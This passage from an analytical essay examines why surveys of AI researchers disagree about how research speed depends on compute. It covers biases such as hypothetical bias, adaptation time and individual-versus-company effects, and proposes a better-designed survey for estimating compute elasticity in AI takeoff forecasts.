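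The direction of the developers' error is the hardest part to apply to researchers' answers about compute. The developers overrated a tool that most of them liked. If researchers feel similarly about GPUs, they will overstate both what they would gain from more and what they would lose with fewer, and their answers will imply too high an elasticity. But people also tend to be confident in their own ingenuity. Researchers who are sure they could work around a shortage will overstate how much of their speed they would keep, and the true elasticity will be higher than their answers imply.

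## Why the surveys disagree and what such answers can measure

Most surveys of researchers about compute give no compute elasticity, because they didn't ask how research speed would change with a given change in compute. The few that give one disagree widely.

| Year | Respondents | Number | Question | Answer | Compute elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Conference attendees (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 164 | AI progress with unlimited compute | 51% expected at least twice the speed | None |
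| 2021 | Language researchers (Lee and colleagues) | 312 | Important experiments they couldn't run | 57% had at least one | None |
| 2022 | US researchers (Gelles and colleagues) | 410 complete, 123 partial | First use of a doubled budget | About a fifth chose compute | None |
| 2022 | Conference authors (AI Impacts) | 738 | Past progress if computing had become cheaper more slowly | 60% less progress | None for a laboratory |
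| 2023 | Conference authors (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 | Same as in 2022 | Largest effect of five inputs | None |
| 2024 | Academics (Khandelwal and colleagues) | 50 | Access to GPUs, from 1 to 5 | 66% answered 3 or lower | None |
| 2024 | Researchers and engineers (Owen) | 8 | Open questions about automating research | 3 brought up compute | None |
| 2024 | Company researchers (Forethought) | 5 | AI progress with 900 times the labor | 2 to 20 times faster | 0.56 to 0.90 |
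| 2024 | Sholto Douglas, on a podcast | 1 | Gemini program with ten times the compute | 5 times faster | 0.70 |
| By 2025 | Twitter users (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 185 | Own research with ten times the compute | About 1.7 times faster | 0.23 |
| By 2025 | Safety researchers on Slack (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 6 | Own research with ten times more, and with a tenth | 1.18 times the speed; 60% of the speed | 0.07; 0.22 |
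| 2025 | Company researchers, academics and others (Field and colleagues) | 25 | Limits on automated research | 11 brought up compute | None |
| 2025 | AI researchers (AI Futures Project) | Not reported | Research with a tenth of the experiment compute | Model uses about 40% of the speed | 0.40 |
| 2025 | Forecasters' own guesses (Kokotajlo and Lifland; Greenblatt) | 3 | Research at leading companies | No survey | 0.40 to 0.50 |

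The range for Forethought's interviews assumes that the exponents on labor and compute add up to 1. Apart from those interviews and Douglas's offhand guess, the elasticities run from 0.07 to 0.50. With a tenth of the compute, researchers would keep 85% of their speed at an elasticity of 0.07 and 32% at 0.50. With their compute unchanged, researchers who thought 30 times as fast would make 24 times the progress at 0.07 and 5.5 times at 0.50.

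Some of the spread comes from who answered, since heavy users of compute depend on it more than typical users do. But even if the same people had answered all of these questions, their answers would probably have differed quite a bit from one question to another.

### One researcher's compute and everyone's

The Twitter and Slack polls asked people about their own research, but a takeoff forecast depends on the effect on a whole company, which can be very different. Suppose ten teams each run one experiment a week, using all of their GPUs. If every team loses nine tenths of its GPUs, an experiment takes ten weeks, and all ten team leaders can truthfully report keeping 10% of their speed. The company could instead pool the remaining GPUs and run one experiment a week, choosing the best of ten proposals. If the best is usually worth three times the average, the company keeps 30% of its speed.

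Personal answers can also exaggerate the gains from extra compute. Suppose twenty researchers each finish one improvement a quarter, and engineers can safely combine at most 25 improvements in the next big training run. A researcher with ten times the compute might finish two, which implies an elasticity of 0.30. If all twenty did the same, 15 of the 40 improvements would have to wait, so the company would gain only 25%, an elasticity of 0.10.

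The error can go the other way for a whole industry, because laboratories copy one another. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute.

Suppose a company gets half of its progress from copying and half from its own experiments, and the experimental half has an elasticity of 0.40 with respect to compute. If only that company's compute is cut tenfold, it keeps 70% of its speed. If every company suffers the same cut, they all fall to 40%, because there is also less to copy. A forecaster who used the 70% figure to predict the effect of an industry-wide policy would infer an elasticity of 0.15 instead of 0.40. The leading company has less to copy than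 the others, so this error matters more for forecasts about policy than for those about the leader's own takeoff.

### Next month or in two years

The poll questions also didn't specify how long people would have to adjust. Someone who loses 90% of their GPUs might work at 30% of their original speed at first, but at 60% two years later, after moving to ideas that need smaller experiments. The elasticity would then fall from 0.52 to 0.22.

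For an increase, more time to adapt raises the elasticity instead. With two years to adapt, the difference between the Slack group's answers for a cut and for an increase would probably shrink and might reverse.

A participant in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* made a similar objection to its comparison. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, but it must use them with methods developed for a very different mix of chips and staff. If labor had always been so scarce, training runs would use far more chips at once and might finish in a day, and companies would have automated much more of the routine tuning. The participant thought AI progress in such a world would be slower than today's but drastically faster than SlowCorp's. Part of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from the sudden change, so the comparison exaggerates how much AutomatedCorp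 would gain from extra labor.

Estimates from company budgets mostly measure what happens after people adapt. Research compute has grown enormously, but researchers had time to change their methods as it grew. A budget study and a poll could therefore disagree even if both were accurate.

The long-run answer may be the better one for a takeoff. AI researchers who think 30 times as fast would do two years of thinking in 24 days. If they adapted that quickly, the multiplier in the example would soon rise from 5 to 14. But people also adapt by running experiments, which wouldn't finish any sooner, so adapting would probably take longer than 24 days. For a sudden cap on compute, a forecaster needs the short-run answer for the first months and the long-run answer after that.

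### Different meanings of progress

"Progress" can mean more papers, a finished project or a more capable model, and survey answers can depend heavily on which is measured. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on which of three questions people answered. For example, AI can quickly build an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data that would have taken much longer by hand but may hardly matter to the project.

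Extra GPUs could have the same effect, because many of the additional experiments weren't worth running before. If a question about ten times the compute were equally sensitive to wording, the answers would range from 1.4 to 3 times the speed, and the implied elasticities from 0.15 to 0.48. This range covers most of the spread among the polls and forecasters' guesses.

Respondents also confuse how much faster people work with how much faster their company makes progress. The AI 2027 forecasters asked five current or former company researchers how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, and got answers ranging from about 1.05 to 2 times. One of the forecasters thought, based on other answers on the same form, that at least two of the five hadn't understood the difference between faster work and faster progress.

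When respondents misunderstand a question about compute, they are more likely to be confusing a project with a model. Respondents who count the benefit of larger training runs will give answers that imply a higher elasticity.

A careful definition of progress helps. For a study forecasting the acceleration of AI research, METR (2025) questioned eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The study defined progress by how an imaginary panel of experts would judge the relative economic value of models, because the usual measure, how well a model predicts text, misses the gains from reasoning.

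Even then, some disagreement will remain. METR worded two of its questions about value so that the answers should have been about the same, yet they differed noticeably. Still, answers to the three questions were moderately correlated, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for poor data, so people weren't answering at random.

### Answers that cost nothing

A researcher who claims that ten times the compute would double their speed gives up nothing by saying so. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. People often say they would pay more for something than they do when asked for the money. In a survey about compute, this bias would usually inflate both the estimated gains from more GPUs and the elasticity.

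METR's survey shows some signs of such exaggeration. On two or more questions, seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, and some offered more than their whole salary. METR considers these offers weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit from a worker's tools.

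Company staff may also gain from calling compute scarce. A team that wants more GPUs has to persuade managers that it needs them, and a company raising money for data centers wants investors to believe that chips are its main constraint. The informal polls show little sign of this bias, since many respondents expected only small gains from ten times the compute. But those respondents had no GPUs to gain from their answers, so interviews with company staff deserve more suspicion.

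METR suggests that a future survey actually take away some respondents' AI tools for a month, with a known probability. A company could do something similar with GPUs. It would ask each team leader how many extra GPUs would make up for losing one position, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the leader's figure, the trade goes ahead at the offered number. Leaders do best by answering honestly, because asking for too many GPUs means missing trades that would help the team, and asking for too few may mean having to accept a bad one.

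The answer would also give an elasticity. The leader of a ten-person team with 1,000 GPUs might be willing to give up one position for 150 more GPUs. If the exponents are constant and add up to 1, then 1.15^*a* × 0.9^(1−*a*) = 1, so the elasticity *a* is 0.43. If the leader wanted 400 more GPUs for the position, it would be 0.24. These estimates apply only to small changes for one team, and some leaders may care about team size for its own sake.

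An easier remedy is to warn people about the bias before they answer. METR's employees, who knew more about the earlier trial in which developers misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. That suggests a warning might work. METR leans toward thinking that this knowledge made the employees' answers more accurate, but the employees may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their kind of work.

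### From a tenfold cut to a thousandfold one

Forecasters have to extrapolate from answers about a tenfold cut in compute to much larger cuts. The table shows how much the results depend on the formula, for researchers who would keep 40% of their speed with a tenth of the compute. As before, ρ sets how easily labor can replace compute, and the exponent is constant when ρ is zero.

| ρ | Speed left with a thirtieth of the compute | Speed left with a thousandth |
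|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 6.4% |
| −0.2 | 24% | 2.9% |
| −0.5 | 21% | 1.2% |

For researchers who think 30 times as fast, the multiplier is between 6 and 8 with any of these formulas. Extrapolating from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one therefore adds fairly little error, and the 22% that Kokotajlo and Lifland used is within the range. For researchers who think a thousand times as fast, the multiplier could be 64 or 12, depending on the formula. If ρ is below zero, a constant exponent overstates the remaining speed.

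Smooth formulas can also miss sudden losses. A team with 64 GPUs has about six left after a tenfold cut and two after a thirtyfold one. If its model needs the memory of four GPUs, the team can still run it after the first cut but not the second. But someone who does a fifth of their useful work without GPUs keeps about 20% of their speed however large the cut is.

### Answers that go out of date

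Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year. At that rate, a company's compute grows tenfold in 25 months. This partly supports the polls, because a researcher with a few years at the same company has worked there when it had a tenth of today's compute. But companies have also hired many more people. If staff numbers double every year, compute per researcher takes almost six years to grow tenfold, and few people have stayed at one company that long.

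AI has taken over much of the coding. According to Kwa, code output per Anthropic contributor rose to 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the spring of 2026. Some of that code is needlessly long or not very useful, but faster coding can still change a researcher's answer about compute even if the experiments stay the same.

Suppose a project takes five days of coding followed by five days of experiments. With ten times the compute, the experiments might take half a day, and the project would go 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes 0.6 days, and the same increase in compute then makes the project 5 times as fast. The elasticity of project speed with respect to compute rises from 0.26 to 0.70.

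Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly guessed that a company's best team would work only about 1.5 times as fast with all of the company's compute instead of a fifth, because the GPUs would be mostly idle while people wrote code. Once AI does the coding, they expect the same increase in compute to make the team about 5 times as fast. Those guesses imply elasticities of 0.25 and 1. Answers from 2024 or early 2025 therefore probably understate how much research at the leading companies depends on compute now.

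Repeating a survey would help even if people always exaggerate. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, the reported speedup from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think those levels are probably too high, but they still use the trend, because the real speedup must have grown quickly unless the exaggeration grew too. The same reasoning would apply if companies asked a question about compute every six months. METR also wants to survey the same people again, to compare the gains they predicted for 2027 with the gains they report then.

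### A better survey

A better survey would draw its sample from staff lists at the leading companies. METR got answers from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and an employer can get a much higher response rate. The sample should cover roles such as pretraining, later training, infrastructure and safety, plus the managers who divide up the GPUs. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may give more grounded answers. If elasticities vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of forty answers from one role is accurate to within about 0.06, apart from any bias. Two hundred people in five roles, forty from each, would be enough.

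Each person should get only a few questions, because many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue. A good question might be: "Next month, your company's GPUs for experiments are cut to a tenth of their current number, while its staff and its big training runs stay the same. Once people have had two years to adapt, how many months will the company need to make the algorithmic gains it now makes in twelve?" An answer of 30 months would mean that algorithmic progress runs at 40% of its current speed. The survey would define algorithmic gains as a reduction in the compute needed to train a model as good as today's best.

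Other respondents, chosen at random, would get different versions of the question. Compute could fall to a half or a thirtieth, or rise twofold or thirtyfold. People could have one month to adapt, or the question could be about the respondent's own team. Comparing the groups would show how much each detail affects the answers, which a survey with a single version can't do.

The survey also needs matching questions about labor and data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland doubts this, which is one reason he moved his own median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. A question about having much less new training data would give him better evidence for that adjustment.

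Three questions could test how well labor replaces compute, by asking how much speed would change with ten times the compute, ten times the staff, and ten times both. If the exponents are constant, the answer for both is the product of the other two answers, whatever the exponents are. With equal weights and ρ = −0.5, ten times either input gives 2.3 times the speed, so the product is 5.3, but ten times both gives 10. An answer for both that is well above the product would therefore be evidence that neither labor nor compute can easily replace the other. The test is less useful when ρ is close to zero, since at −0.2 the product is 7.7, which few people could distinguish from 10.

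Surveys should also ask respondents to explain their answers. Lifland has said that he would correct survey results less if respondents wrote out how they got from faster work to faster progress, and if he could exclude those who had misunderstood. A survey could also include questions with known answers, such as how long the respondent's last five experiments waited for GPUs. The company could check these answers against its cluster logs and give more weight to respondents who remember accurately. Poor recall would be a reason to doubt a respondent's estimate of the effect of a tenfold cut, though people who remember waiting times well may still misjudge it.

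*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a trial of randomized compute budgets. This would be the most valuable check if the company also asked everyone beforehand how much they would expect to get done if their team had to work with half its usual GPUs for two months. If the teams given half their GPUs predicted that they would keep 70% of their speed but kept 80%, their true elasticity would be 0.32 instead of 0.51. The company could then reduce the elasticities from its other short-run questions by a similar proportion, though only with caution for questions about very large compute cuts.

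Companies could compare the results with other records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track how researchers spend their time, how they divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital such as chips. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Companies could include a compute elasticity in the same reports.

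None of this would cost much by these companies' standards. METR paid most of its participants, on average about $200 each, so paying 200 people would cost around $40,000. The companies would lose more from the research that the randomly chosen teams couldn't do.
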